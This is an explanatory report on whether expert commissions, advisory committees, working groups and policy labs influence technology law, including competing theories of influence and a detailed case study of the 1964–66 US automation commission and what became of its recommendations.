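# Do expert commissions, invited forums and policy labs change technology law?

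## What these bodies are and how advice can become law

Governments often respond to a new technology by asking a chosen group of experts, executives and officials what the law should be. Universities, foundations and think tanks assemble similar groups on their own initiative. Their advice only sometimes becomes law. In 1978 a United States commission proposed wording to bring computer programs under copyright, and Congress enacted most of it two years later. According to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014), a 1966 commission on automation and jobs wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, but Congress never gave it that duty.

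Two cases cannot settle whether these bodies change technology law. A law may resemble a commission's advice without being influenced by it, and the commissions people remember are seldom typical.

### Types of body

A body's name is a poor guide to what kind of body it is. Some federal bodies called commissions are permanent regulators, and some temporary commissions are called boards, panels or task forces. More useful distinctions are who chooses the members, what they have to produce and whether anyone has to respond to them.

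| Body | Who chooses the members | What it must produce | Who must reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convening: a meeting or series of meetings that aims to inform or shape policy | The organiser | Nothing, though many organisers publish a summary | Nobody |
| Commission: a temporary body that studies one question | Legislators, a government or private institutions | A report with recommendations | Usually nobody |
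| Advisory committee: outsiders who advise a government department or agency | The department or agency, or whoever the founding law names | Advice on the matters the agency refers to it | Depends on the law that governs it |
| Working group: a small invited group with a drafting task | The sponsor who wants the text | That text, such as principles, a report or a draft bill | Nobody, though the sponsor usually wants to use it |
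| Policy lab: a standing unit in a university, government or nonprofit | The host institution, which hires staff | Whatever proposals it decides to develop | Nobody |

The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, two Washington think tanks, launched a private commission on June 11, 2026 to advise on AI and the American workforce, according to City Colleges of Chicago's *AEI-Urban Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* (2026). It has 20 commissioners, a co-director from each institute and a research team. Officials don't have to read its report, but members of Congress may do so because Paul Ryan, a former Speaker of the House, is taking part.

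Congressional commissions are the best documented of these bodies. No law defines the term. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for members of Congress, defines one in *Congressional Commissions* (2026) as a temporary, independent body of several members that Congress establishes to advise or commemorate. It reports to Congress, and legislators appoint at least some of its members. CRS counted 174 of them between 1989 and 2025. Several dealt with technology, including commissions on electronic commerce and online child protection in 1998, artificial intelligence and national security in 2018, and emerging biotechnology in 2021.

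The total includes bodies such as the Route 66 Centennial Commission, whose job is to organise a celebration. In the 2017 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions*, 79 percent of the commissions counted were policy commissions and 14 percent were commemorative. CRS also warns that deciding what counts takes judgement, and that a search can miss commissions created deep inside long omnibus laws. The 2017 edition found 107 commissions for 1989 to 2016, while the tables in the 2026 edition list 145 for the same years under almost the same definition. Any estimate of the share of commissions that change the law therefore depends on a count that grew by more than a third between the two editions.

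Congress usually doesn't have to act on a commission's advice, or even reply to it, but it has sometimes bound itself in advance. For five rounds of military base closures, it agreed to consider the commission's list under a "fast track" procedure, so that members could not amend the list to save bases in their own districts.

The President has a duty to answer some bodies. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 defines "advisory committee" broadly enough to include many commissions, and it requires balanced membership. As enacted, the act requires the President to tell Congress, within one year of a public report from a committee that advises him, what action he proposes or why he proposes none.

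In the mid-1970s the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reviewed several commissions in *Better Followup System Needed To Deal With Recommendations By Study Commissions*. White House staff had refused even to accept the 1968 report of the National Commission on Urban Problems, and a House committee wanted the new rule requiring a presidential response partly to prevent a repeat. The President answered the National Commission on Materials Policy after the one-year deadline, and nobody set up a system to carry out the recommendations he agreed with. Congress had written a duty to comment into the law that created the National Water Commission, but the President sent no comments.

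The 1974 law that created the Commission on Federal Paperwork was stricter, requiring the President's budget office to report progress every six months. GAO's 1980 review, *Program To Follow Up Federal Paperwork Commission Recommendations Is in Trouble*, concluded that the programme needed a redesign and stronger leadership. A duty to reply seems to produce replies sometimes and action much less often.

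A recent Senate bill, from the 2025–2026 U.S. Congress, would create an Economy of the Future Commission to write consensus legislative recommendations on the economic effects of AI. Party leaders in the two chambers would choose ten members, and four deputy secretaries from the executive branch would serve without a vote, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish the Economy of the Future Commission*. Most bills that would create commissions never pass.

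### From advice to law

For advice to become federal law in the United States, somebody has to put the subject on the agenda and write a bill. A committee has to approve the bill, both chambers have to pass it in identical form, and the President has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto. The law then needs money, and agencies and courts have to apply it. Advice can be taken up or dropped at any of these stages.

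Advice enters lawmaking most easily at the agenda stage. According to CRS, a commission's report may temporarily draw attention to a subject that otherwise gets little. But the report has to arrive while people still care, and commissions can be slow for a technology that changes every few months. Some congressional commissions have had less than six months to finish and others three years or more. Britain's royal commissions are similar temporary bodies, which the government appoints in the name of the Crown. Of the 33 post-war royal commissions that reported, 20 took at least two years to produce a first report, according to the Institute for Government's *The lost world of royal commissions*.

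Turning advice into a bill is harder, because somebody must convert a recommendation into a legal command. GAO found that commissions often made this difficult because their reports did not pinpoint the action to take or name the agency responsible, and some overlooked laws Congress had just passed on the same problem. A working group that hands over a finished draft has already done this conversion, which is one reason to treat such groups separately from commissions.

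The Public Land Law Review Commission, which studied the laws on federal land, had nearly every advantage, yet its advice at first stalled in committee and on the floor. Thirteen of its 19 members sat in Congress, including its chairman, who also chaired the House committee that would handle any bill. The commission published 137 recommendations in June 1970. Its chairman and colleagues introduced a bill to put its principles into law, the Interior Department backed a rival bill, and neither passed. The Senate approved a land-use planning bill in 1972 and again in 1973, and in 1974 it approved a founding charter for the Bureau of Land Management, the agency that runs much of the federal land. The House passed none of them. GAO presented the case as a prime example of neglect. Then, in October 1976, Congress enacted a charter for the bureau. At least that part of the advice would therefore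 count as rejected in a study ending in 1975 and as adopted in one ending in 1977.

At the signature stage, a president or governor can reject a bill, and that one person's decision may undo years of expert work on it.

In Congress, a law that creates a programme normally only authorises spending, and legislators vote on the actual funds separately, later and usually year by year. They can also cut the funds without changing the law. Funding for the main federal job-training programme of the 1970s fell from about $8 billion in fiscal 1980 to about $3 billion in fiscal 1982 while its statute remained in force, according to GAO's *Advances In Automation Prompt Concern Over Increased U.S. Unemployment* (1982).

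Applying a recommendation is the last step and can take the longest. The Commission on Government Procurement, which studied federal purchasing, made 149 recommendations in 1972 and got the organised follow-up that GAO recommended for other advisory bodies. A few years later, in *Executive Branch Actions on Recommendations of the Commission on Government Procurement*, GAO expected the government to adopt a majority of them, but officials had completed only about 10 percent of the steps needed to put them into effect. GAO reported in *Legislative Recommendations of the Commission on Government Procurement* (1978) that 7 of the 57 recommendations that needed Congress had become law, 21 were in pending bills, and Congress had not acted on the other 29. How successful the commission was depends on whether one counts recommendations accepted, enacted or applied.

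Advice can also take effect outside this route. An agency can follow a recommendation through regulation, without a new statute, or another legislature can adopt it. Tony Blair's government rejected a royal commission's approach to long-term care for the elderly, mainly because of the cost, but Scotland adopted the commission's idea of largely free care. A study that checked only the laws passed in London would count the commission's advice as a failure.

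### Four tests of influence

A claim that some body "led to" a law can mean several things, so it helps to separate four tests.

A documented link is a record that lawmakers used the advice, such as a committee report that cites it or a bill whose opening findings refer to it. Such credit is easy to give. In 1971 the Interior Department told a House subcommittee that its land bill related to over 100 of the land commission's 137 recommendations, but did not explain how. A legislator can also borrow a clause without mentioning its source.

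A text match means that wording or provisions in the law correspond to what the body recommended. It is strongest as evidence of influence when the shared feature is arbitrary, such as an odd phrase or a threshold that could easily have been another number. A match on a general requirement, such as "reasonable security", is very weak evidence.

A body's influence, in the ordinary sense, is the difference between the actual law and what the law would have been had the body never met. Nobody can observe this counterfactual directly.

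A provision is durable if it stays in force and funded, and if agencies and courts apply it. A check of the statute book alone would miss events like the job-training cuts.

Suppose a state commission on delivery drones recommends that drones keep 60 metres away from schools. The legislature enacts that distance, and the committee thanks the commission by name in its report on the bill. The law then matches the recommendation, and there is a documented link between them. But suppose also that a drone makers' association had sent the same clause to the bill's sponsor a month before the commission first met, and that two neighbouring states with no commission enacted it that same year. The commission probably just passed along a clause that the legislature would have enacted anyway. A researcher who read only the commission's files would not learn this.

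Evidence of what the law would have been without a commission has to come from outside the commission's own records. Researchers can look for drafts that predate the commission, or compare places that had one with similar places that did not. Occasionally, they can run an experiment in which only some legislators receive the advice. Each method has problems. In comparisons, for example, the places that appoint commissions may already be more willing to legislate.

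In Britain, it is also hard to tell whether a commission caused a law. The Institute for Government rates two royal commissions as highly influential. One, appointed in 1977, directly influenced the 1984 act on police powers and the creation of an independent prosecution service. The other, from 1991, led to a body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice. Both dealt with criminal justice, where, the institute notes, broad agreement is highly desirable. Royal commissions have had less effect on disputed social and constitutional questions. Commissions may work best when they can build on agreement. It is equally possible that where people already agree, the law would have passed anyway and the commission gets the credit. A commission can also raise its own success rate by recommending only what it expects to pass.

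Influence also comes in degrees, and some of it leaves no text in a law that can be matched to a body's advice. A body might bring a law forward by three years, alter one clause, or persuade legislators to drop a bad bill. The automation commission concluded in 1966 that automation would not cause severe unemployment over the next decade, a forecast that GAO judged correct in 1982. Legislators who believed the forecast had less reason to legislate.

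### Which cases get remembered

Most arguments about expert bodies rest on examples, which are not a random sample. Commissions whose advice became law are easier to find than those Congress ignored, because they leave a statute, court cases that discuss their reports and members who are glad to tell the story, rather than just a report in an archive.

Remembering successes more often than failures can greatly distort the apparent success rate. Suppose 100 commissions report and 10 of them change the law. If writers later remember 9 of the 10 successes but only 9 of the 90 failures, half the cases on their list will be successes, although the true rate was one in ten. Adding more examples from the same memories would not correct this.

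Lists of commissions can also overstate failure. GAO's mid-1970s study described four commissions whose reports got too little attention and one that got proper follow-up. GAO picked the four because they illustrated the problem, which is a sensible way to argue for a better follow-up system but doesn't show how often commissions succeed. A success rate also depends on whether it includes commissions that never gave advice. Of the 37 royal commissions that British governments established from 1945 on, four never reported because the government closed them down first. Those four should be counted when the question is what happens after a government appoints a commission, but not when it is what happens to the advice.

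The remedy is to start from a list compiled without regard to outcomes and trace every body on it. The CRS catalogue comes close to such a list for congressional commissions, but it leaves out presidential, state and private commissions, as well as working groups and policy labs. Private convenings are even harder to trace, because their organisers need not publish who came or what they proposed.

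## Why governments convene experts, and what each explanation predicts

Knowing how often advice becomes law would not tell us why it does. A government may appoint a commission because it wants the advice, or because it wants press coverage of an issue to fade. Scholars disagree about which motive is more common and whether the motive affects the law.

### Credibility

Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, argues in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) that a commission works by making a reform politically safe. Tama starts from the premise that Washington favours leaving things as they are, because parties fight, agencies defend their territory, and most significant bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A commission can bring together respected people from both parties who don't answer to the President or Congress. When they all sign one report, politicians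 learn that its proposals are sound and that both sides can live with them. The proposals then become a focal point, an option that negotiators can settle on because each expects the others to do the same.

Tama thinks a commission's appeal does not usually come from technical expertise. A unanimous panel of retired senators should therefore achieve more than a divided panel of engineers.

Tama expects a commission to have most effect after a crisis, which he defines as a disaster or a government scandal. He calls commissions that respond to a crisis "crisis commissions" and those created in calmer times to advance a policy "agenda commissions". He also expects commissions created by the executive branch to have more effect, because it appoints members faster and they tend to be less polarised, so they can finish while people still care. Finally, he expects a narrow mandate to help, since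 members agree more easily on a small subject and can campaign for a short list of proposals.

Tama's opening example is the commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, which President George W. Bush appointed in February 2004 after inspectors found no such weapons in Iraq. Bush mainly wanted to defuse the scandal before an election, and few observers expected much. The commission reported in March 2005 with 74 proposals, including a reorganisation of national security work at the FBI and the Justice Department. The FBI's director opposed the plan for the bureau, but Bush's homeland security adviser pressed the reluctant agencies, and both reorganisations went ahead within a year. A senior FBI official told Tama that the bureau had resisted and that the change happened because of the commission. This is better evidence of the commission's effect than a commissioner's own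 account, because it comes from an agency that opposed the change. However, a determined president could overrule the objectors in this case, while a new technology statute usually needs Congress.

Reviewers in Holsti, Dahl and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (2012) pointed out an awkward case for the theory. The commission Tama rated highest, on the attacks of September 11, 2001, was a congressional body with a broad mandate. Tama answers that a commission's conduct also matters, and that this one was unanimous and lobbied hard for its proposals. An earlier congressional inquiry into the same attacks is a rough comparison. Some of its members dissented harshly, and its proposals won little public support. Congress adopted the later commission's plan for a director of national intelligence, though with weaker powers than the commission wanted.

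However, the idea of such a director went back at least to 1971. Tama accepts that most commission recommendations are old and says that the commission gives them bipartisan credibility. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because finding the same proposal in an older document no longer counts as evidence against the commission's influence. The crisis alone might also explain the reform. To rule that out, a researcher would have to check whether reform was rarer after crises that did not lead to a commission.

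Tama tested the theory only on national security, although he expects commissions on domestic issues to have similar effects after a crisis. Its predictions for technology law are mostly discouraging. Congress created the 2018 commission on artificial intelligence and national security without a disaster or scandal to prompt it, which makes it an agenda commission, a type Tama expects to change little.

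### Delay and blame avoidance

Barack Obama joked as a candidate in 2008 that "commission" was Washington-speak for "we'll get back to you later", but he created several as president. Amy Zegart, a political scientist who had analysed every presidential commission over a 20-year period, called them "almost worthless in terms of policy impact" but said they had "tremendous political value" (KPBS, *Once A Critic, Obama Now Embraces Commissions*, 2010).

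Zegart saw reasons for presidents to use commissions besides hiding behind them. She said that a president always has more issues than time, so putting one off can be sensible, and that presidents turn to commissions more when the existing bureaucracy can't solve a problem. Tama's *A Theory of Commission Influence* (2011) draws on her 2004 article on commissions, among other works, for a longer list of purposes, from obtaining ideas and building consensus to heading off somebody else's initiative. One commission can serve several of these purposes at once.

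Scholars have worked out the blame-avoidance mechanism most fully for British public inquiries, which investigate past failures. *If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) collects the supposed advantages for a minister who appoints one. The appointment takes the subject out of party argument and buys time until public anger fades or an election passes. It suggests that the minister isn't one of the wrongdoers, and it may block a rival investigation. If a judge later writes a mild report, the minister benefits from the judge's authority. Ministers also have a good deal of control over inquiries. *The New Politics of Public Inquiries* (Flinders, 2024) describes how they could traditionally set the terms of reference, appoint the chair and ignore the recommendations.

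The evidence for the motive is fairly good. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010) analysed British decisions on whether to hold an inquiry after a crisis and found that short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity strongly influenced these decisions.

The tactic may not work on the public. In two web experiments with 474 British citizens, Sulitzeanu-Kenan found no evidence that appointing an inquiry lowered the blame people put on the minister, or that people trusted an inquiry's report more than a politician's speech. People found a report credible when they found its content acceptable. In the United States, Miller and Reeves (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, ran four survey experiments and found no significant difference in approval between a president who acted alone and one who handed the decision to a commission.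 Politicians may be wrong about the benefit, or they may benefit from the delay itself, which these experiments did not measure.

The delay explanation predicts that the law will change little, especially when leaders appoint a commission under pressure. Tama, by contrast, argues that commissions formed to deflect pressure lead to more reform than those formed to influence policy, because the pressure that worries a president also creates an opportunity for change.

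Zegart's own findings seem to contradict this. She reviewed 12 major commissions and task forces on intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the September 11 attacks, and found that most had recommended similar reforms and that little had happened. Tama gives two reasons for the difference. She asked whether the government had implemented recommendations, while he asked whether it had adopted them. He also notes that most of the commissions she reviewed worked without a major crisis. If the second reason explains the difference, her evidence is about agenda commissions and does not settle what happens to bodies leaders appoint in a scandal.

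Leaders can also lose control of a commission. After the Detroit riot of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission on civil disorders, chaired by Governor Otto Kerner of Illinois. Its report blamed white society for the ghetto, implied that Johnson's social programmes were not working and sold more than two million copies, according to Tama (2011) in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*. The commission failed to shield Johnson from blame, but it produced no significant change in policy, which fits the delay explanation's prediction that the law will stay the same.

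If legislators shelve a bill to wait for a commission, the delay is a kind of influence that a count of adopted recommendations won't include.

### Information for legislators who already agree

Legislators have little time and few staff, and most can work seriously on only a handful of subjects. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) starts from this shortage and describes lobbying as a matching grant of policy information, political intelligence and labour. Lobbyists give it to legislators who already share their aims, so that those legislators can do more of what they wanted to do. Earlier theories treated lobbying as an exchange, in which groups buy votes, or as persuasion, in which they change minds.

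Suppose a legislator cares about both facial recognition and housing, and has 100 staff hours to spend. Researching and drafting a facial recognition bill would take 80 hours, so she works on housing. Then a university group gives her office a draft, a summary of the evidence and answers to likely objections, which cuts the work to 20 hours. She introduces the bill because it now takes less staff time, not because her opinion of facial recognition has changed. The same help would not lead a colleague who opposes such a law to introduce one, since he would not spend even 20 hours on it.

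Hall and Miler extend the idea to legislators' oversight of government agencies. Challenging an agency takes a lot of effort and brings a legislator little reward, and they argue that lobbyists make it easier for sympathetic members. Neither work is about commissions. The theory fits policy labs and working groups best, because these often supply drafts and staff work directly. It fits commissions less well, because a long report saves a legislator little labour until somebody turns it into a bill.

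If the subsidy theory is right, advice should lead already sympathetic legislators to introduce more bills and amendments and hold more hearings, but convert few opponents. The effect should also be larger where legislators have fewer staff. Evidence that briefings regularly change opponents' votes, or that sympathetic legislators do no more with the help than without it, would count against the theory.

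Officials in the executive branch can use outsiders in a similar way. In *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, Feinstein and Hemel (2020) found that Democratic administrations seem to rely more on advisory committees at agencies with relatively conservative career staff, such as the Pentagon, and Republican ones at agencies with liberal staff, such as the Environmental Protection Agency. In their four case studies, political appointees turned to committees for expertise when civil servants resisted the administration's agenda. On this evidence, appointees choose experts to suit a policy they already favour, so an agency's agreement with its committee would be weak evidence that the committee changed anything.

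### Policy windows

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, an influential book by the political scientist John Kingdon, describes three streams that run mostly separately: problems that people notice, policy ideas that specialists develop, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A window opens when an event or a change of government brings a subject to the top of the agenda. Advocates who have an idea ready can then attach it to the problem, but they must act quickly, before the window closes.

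On this view, a commission's main service may be to produce a proposal that politicians can take up later. In January 2001 a commission under the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years. The news media barely covered its report, and the new Bush administration largely ignored it. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman called the two chairmen to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, combining about 22 organisations and 180,000 employees. A congressional aide told Tama that the department would not exist without the commission.

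It is hard to know whether the aide was right. After the attacks Congress was under pressure to make a large change, and it might have merged the same agencies without a report to copy. The case also complicates Tama's theory, which predicts that an agenda commission like Hart and Rudman's will have little effect. The commission's advice succeeded because a crisis arrived later. Whether a researcher counts it as a success therefore depends on when they check, as with the public land commission's proposals of 1970.

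The window explanation predicts long gaps between advice and law, with the timing of laws depending on events rather than on when the report came out. It would look wrong if legislators adopted advice at a steady rate regardless of the news, or if the laws they passed in a crisis usually came from ideas nobody had proposed before it.

### Capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. Industries can offer politicians votes and money, and in return they seek subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back competing products, and fixed prices.

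In the classic theory, as Engstrom (2013) explains, the mechanism depends on unequal stakes. Suppose a licensing rule would earn four firms $10 million each and cost 100 million consumers 50 cents each. Consumers would lose $50 million in total, and the firms would gain $40 million. Each firm would pay for a lobbyist, but no consumer would spend an afternoon to save 50 cents. A commission could worsen this imbalance by giving the firms seats, or reduce it by giving seats to consumer representatives who could not otherwise afford to take part.

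Many writers have used "capture" loosely, for any rule that an industry likes. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss tried to define it more precisely in a book they edited, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Under their definition, which Wallach discusses in a review, regulation is captured only when it consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. In one chapter, Carpenter calls the field's standards of evidence "rather low" and sets out what a proper case needs. A researcher has to state what the public interest required, in a form that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. The researcher also has to show that the industry sought the move and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

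This test is demanding when applied to a commission. A participant list full of executives shows only that firms had an opportunity to influence the commission. Better evidence would be a draft from before the commission met, a company's written request for a change, and a final recommendation that includes the change. Even then, the change might be a good one, since people in an industry often know where a rule would fail. The test can also miss real influence, because officials may come to share an industry's outlook through friendship and respect, without any plan on the industry's part.

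Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture, where regulation does the public more harm than good, from weak capture, where it still benefits the public, but less than it could. They suspect that weak capture affects most regulation and that strong capture is far less common. So a technology law that companies helped to soften may still be better than no law.

### Where the predictions conflict

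A statute that follows a crisis and a commission's report fits the credibility and window explanations equally well, and may also fit capture if the industry likes the result. Cases where the explanations predict different outcomes are more informative. If unanimous and divided reports lead to legislation equally often after similar crises, the credibility explanation loses its main support, while the window explanation is unaffected. If a policy lab's help makes sympathetic legislators more active but has no effect on opponents, that supports the subsidy theory, though it provides little evidence about commissions.

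| Explanation | Expected effect on law | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Reform soon after a crisis, mostly from unanimous bodies with an executive sponsor and a narrow mandate | Divided reports do as well as unanimous ones, or crises lead to reform as often without a commission |
| Delay and blame avoidance | Little or no change, especially when leaders appoint the body under pressure | Bodies that leaders appoint to defuse a scandal often lead to laws that would not otherwise have passed |
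| Information subsidy | More bills and amendments from legislators who already agree | Advice regularly converts opponents, or allies do no more with it than without it |
| Policy window | Long gaps, then quick adoption of ready-made ideas after an event or election | Adoption at a steady rate whatever the news, or crisis laws built mostly on new ideas |
| Capture | Provisions move towards what the industry sought, at the public's expense | The law is stricter than earlier drafts, or the industry neither sought nor worked for the change |

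## The automation commission of 1964 to 1966

The commission that Congress created in 1964 to study automation is the closest precedent for today's commissions on AI and work. Its founding law, its report and its members' objections to each other's views all survive, which makes it a good case for checking whether later laws were influenced by its recommendations or only resemble them.

### How fear of automation led to a commission

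A ten-month recession pushed American unemployment from 5.0 percent in June 1959 to 7.1 percent in May 1961, and many people blamed machines. *Time* magazine's February 1961 article "The Automation Jobless", recounted by Conversable Economist, reported that many labour experts thought automation was a large part of the problem. Some worried that new industries would create too few jobs to replace those lost to machines. In May, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for a programme to retrain several hundred thousand workers.

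In 1962 the researcher Donald Michael published a pamphlet on "cybernation", his word for computer-controlled automation, and proposed public works like those of the 1930s. In March 1964 a group of economists, activists and union veterans called the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution wrote to President Lyndon Johnson. According to Elrod (2018), in *Fully Automated Luxury Socialism*, they asked for a large expansion of public employment and "an unqualified right to an income". The *New York Times* put the letter on its front page.

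Johnson (1964) asked Congress for a commission in the same month, in his March 9 *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*. He wrote that technology was raising living standards but also putting people out of work, and he enclosed a draft bill from the Secretary of Labor. He did not mention public jobs or a guaranteed income. The request fits the delay explanation because an election was eight months away, although Johnson also urged Congress to pass the bill promptly.

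Congress created the commission in August with *Public Law 88-444* (1964). The President would appoint 14 members from outside government with the Senate's consent, including at least four drawn equally from labour and management. The heads of ten federal departments and agencies would form a committee to advise them. The law capped the budget at $1 million and set a deadline of January 1, 1966 for the final report. The report was to recommend specific steps for federal, state and local governments, but the law did not require anyone to reply to it.

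### Members and meetings

Johnson chose the members in December 1964, and they met for two days a month from January 1965. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), listed their posts:

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities (4) | Howard Bowen, president of the University of Iowa and chairman of the commission; the law professor Benjamin Aaron; the sociologist Daniel Bell; the economist Robert Solow |
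| Companies (4) | Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, Edwin Land of Polaroid, Philip Sporn of American Electric Power, Thomas Watson of IBM |
| Unions (3) | Joseph Beirne of the Communications Workers, Albert Hayes of the Machinists, Walter Reuther of the Automobile Workers |
| Others (3) | Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, who ran her own firm; Robert Ryan of a regional development corporation in Pennsylvania; Whitney Young of the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation |

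Watson joined in July 1965, after another member died. He took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers, because IBM made and sold them. Two such recommendations, a national computer system to match workers with jobs and wider use of computers in health care, would have created business for IBM. Watson's dissociation put his conflict of interest on the record, which helps anyone checking later for capture, but he could still have influenced the advice through the discussions.

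All 14 members signed the report, which went to the President and Congress in February 1966. They said it represented their general agreement, not each member's endorsement of every detail, and the footnotes show where they differed. The three union leaders, along with Hoffman and Young, complained that the report lacked urgency. Sporn and Haggerty thought it gave too little credit to technology. The union leaders, along with Bell and Young, also wanted national economic planning, while Sporn objected even to a permanent body of private citizens to study national goals.

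A reviewer in The New York Review of Books in December 1966 thought the commission had reached agreement by leaving out the hardest questions. One was how the government could stimulate demand without losing the benefit to higher wages and prices. If the reviewer was right, a unanimous report may be weaker evidence for politicians than Tama's credibility theory assumes, because members can agree by avoiding what divides them.

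### What the commission concluded about unemployment

Congress had asked how much technology was to blame for unemployment. The commission concluded that technology does much to determine who loses a job and where, but that the general level of unemployment depends mainly on total demand for goods and services.

If each worker produces 3 percent more per hour than last year and the labour force grows by 1.5 percent, output has to grow by about 4.5 percent to keep unemployment steady, or slightly less if people work shorter hours. When output grows more slowly than that, unemployment rises, even if technology improves no faster than expected.

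The commission summarised its findings as "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It found that output had grown by 5.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1953 but only 2.4 percent a year from 1953 to 1960, while the labour force was growing faster than before. It calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising in the later period. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965, although new technology had kept arriving throughout.

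The commission saw some basis for the worry about automation. Output per hour in the private economy had risen by 3.2 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent in the decades before, and the commission expected fast change to continue. But it saw no sign that technology would outrun demand over the next ten years if the government managed demand well.

The reviewer objected that this holds only while people remain useful to employers. The United States had about 20 million horses in 1910, and a commission on horse employment in 1907 would have seen it rising steadily and forecast further growth. Then tractors and trucks arrived, and extra spending could not have brought the work back. On this view, the commission had avoided the real issue, which was how national income would be divided between workers and the owners of machines. GAO later found the commission's forecast correct,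 but that finding covers only a decade, so it doesn't settle the longer-run question.

The finding also weakened the case for new laws. The commission had told Congress that the main cure for the problem it was created to address was ordinary tax and spending policy, which was already working. The rest of its programme was for people who would stay poor or jobless even in a good economy, and they had far less political influence than a general public afraid of losing its jobs.

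### What became of the recommendations by 1975

Congress later enacted some measures that look like the commission's advice.

| Recommendation in 1966 | Position in 1975 | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Government as employer of last resort for the "hard-core unemployed" | Laws of 1971 and 1973 paid for a limited number of public jobs, with no guarantee of work | Partial |
| A floor under family income | The Senate had blocked a plan for families; a 1972 law gave a floor to poor people who were old, blind or disabled | Partial |
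| Free public education for 14 years | No such law; a 1972 law created federal grants for poorer students | Weak |
| A national computer system to match people with jobs | The 1973 law directed the Secretary of Labor to run a computerised job bank | Close |
| Federal control of the state-run employment services | States still ran them with federal money | None |
| Permanent relocation aid for workers stranded in declining areas | Relocation allowances for workers who had lost jobs to imports, but no general programme | Weak |

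Income support came closest to a major success. In August 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan, which would have guaranteed $1,600 a year to a family of four with no other income and added to the wages of poor working families. The House passed it in 1970 and a revised version in 1971. It failed in the Senate, where conservatives thought it too generous and many liberals thought it too small. In 1972 Congress dropped the plan for families and created Supplemental Security Income for poor people who were old, blind or disabled.

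Nixon's plan resembled the commission's proposal, but he could have found the idea elsewhere. The commission had suggested that Congress study a "negative income tax", under which the government pays families whose income falls below a set minimum. As the reviewer noted in 1966, the idea came from Milton Friedman, an economist who had advised the Republican Senator Barry Goldwater. Johnson also appointed a separate commission on income maintenance in 1968. A historian would need evidence such as a White House memo that drew on the automation commission's report to credit it with influencing Nixon's plan.

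The laws that funded public jobs resembled the commission's proposal even less in how they worked. The commission wanted the government to employ people who could not find work even "with the best of fiscal and monetary policies", because they lacked schooling or experience or because employers discriminated against them. Nixon vetoed a bill that included public jobs in 1970. He signed the Emergency Employment Act in July 1971, after unemployment had risen from about 3.5 percent in 1969 to about 6 percent. Most of the act's money became available only when national unemployment reached 4.5 percent, and the jobs were meant to be temporary. The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 merged several training programmes, gave state and local governments much of the control, and paid for public jobs in areas of high unemployment.

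So the commission wanted jobs for people left behind in a boom, while Congress mostly paid for jobs in a slump. Similar wording is poor evidence of influence when the texts differ on the programme's main condition. The jobs also failed the test of durability, because Congress ended them in 1981. The job-training programme that the 1973 law set up, which had included these jobs, lost most of its funds in the early 1980s.

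Of the commission's proposals, computerised job matching is the closest match to a later law, but many officials could have thought of using computers to compare a list of workers with a list of vacancies. The commission also wanted each Federal Reserve Bank, a regional arm of the central bank, to lead economic development in its district, with a capital bank for new companies, technical institutes and a federal executive to coordinate programmes. Few others were likely to suggest that combination, so a law containing it would have been stronger evidence of the commission's influence, but Congress enacted nothing like it.

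In February 1966 the commission recommended extra schooling for disadvantaged children, which the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of April 1965 already funded. A researcher counting the recommendations that match federal statutes would include this one unless they checked the dates.

### The 1980 review of innovation studies

*Federal Industrial Innovation Policy* (Rubinger and Noonan, 1980) is the best contemporary attempt to trace the report's effect, but it covers only part of the report's advice. Written for the Transportation Department, it reviews five government studies of technology and the economy to find out why officials kept studying ways to encourage innovation but rarely adopted any. Besides the automation commission's report, it covers studies by a panel on invention (1967), a commission on foreign trade (1971) and the Commerce Department (1977), and President Jimmy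 Carter's review of industrial innovation (1979).

A Senate subcommittee on employment told the automation commission that it planned to hold hearings on the report, but held none in 1966. Rubinger and Noonan found no other direct connection between the report and legislation.

They added that the report "may very well have left a lasting impression" on influential people who later used its ideas. That caveat is hard to test, but another of their cases gives it some support, with effects that a search of statutes would have missed. Robert Charpie, who chaired the 1967 panel on invention, said that at first the government followed none of its recommendations. National Science Foundation programmes and presidential initiatives later took up several. Charpie also told Congress in 1972 that the panel's most careful readers had been large companies, which had changed how they encouraged new ideas.

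Their finding about the automation commission has two other limits. They were interested in innovation, so they summarised the commission's advice on research funding, government purchasing and university institutes, but did not follow its proposals for an income floor and public jobs through Congress. They also remarked that laws seldom cite the studies behind them. The lack of an evident connection is therefore evidence against a large, direct effect on innovation law, but much weaker evidence about welfare and employment law after 1969.

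Rubinger and Noonan gave several reasons for inaction. Each group started over instead of building on earlier work, and worked apart from the officials who made economic decisions. Congress gave innovation a low priority. Businesses, which might have lobbied for a national policy, disagreed about what the government should do. Rubinger and Noonan also thought the studies were too abstract to identify problems in particular industries that might have drawn public support.

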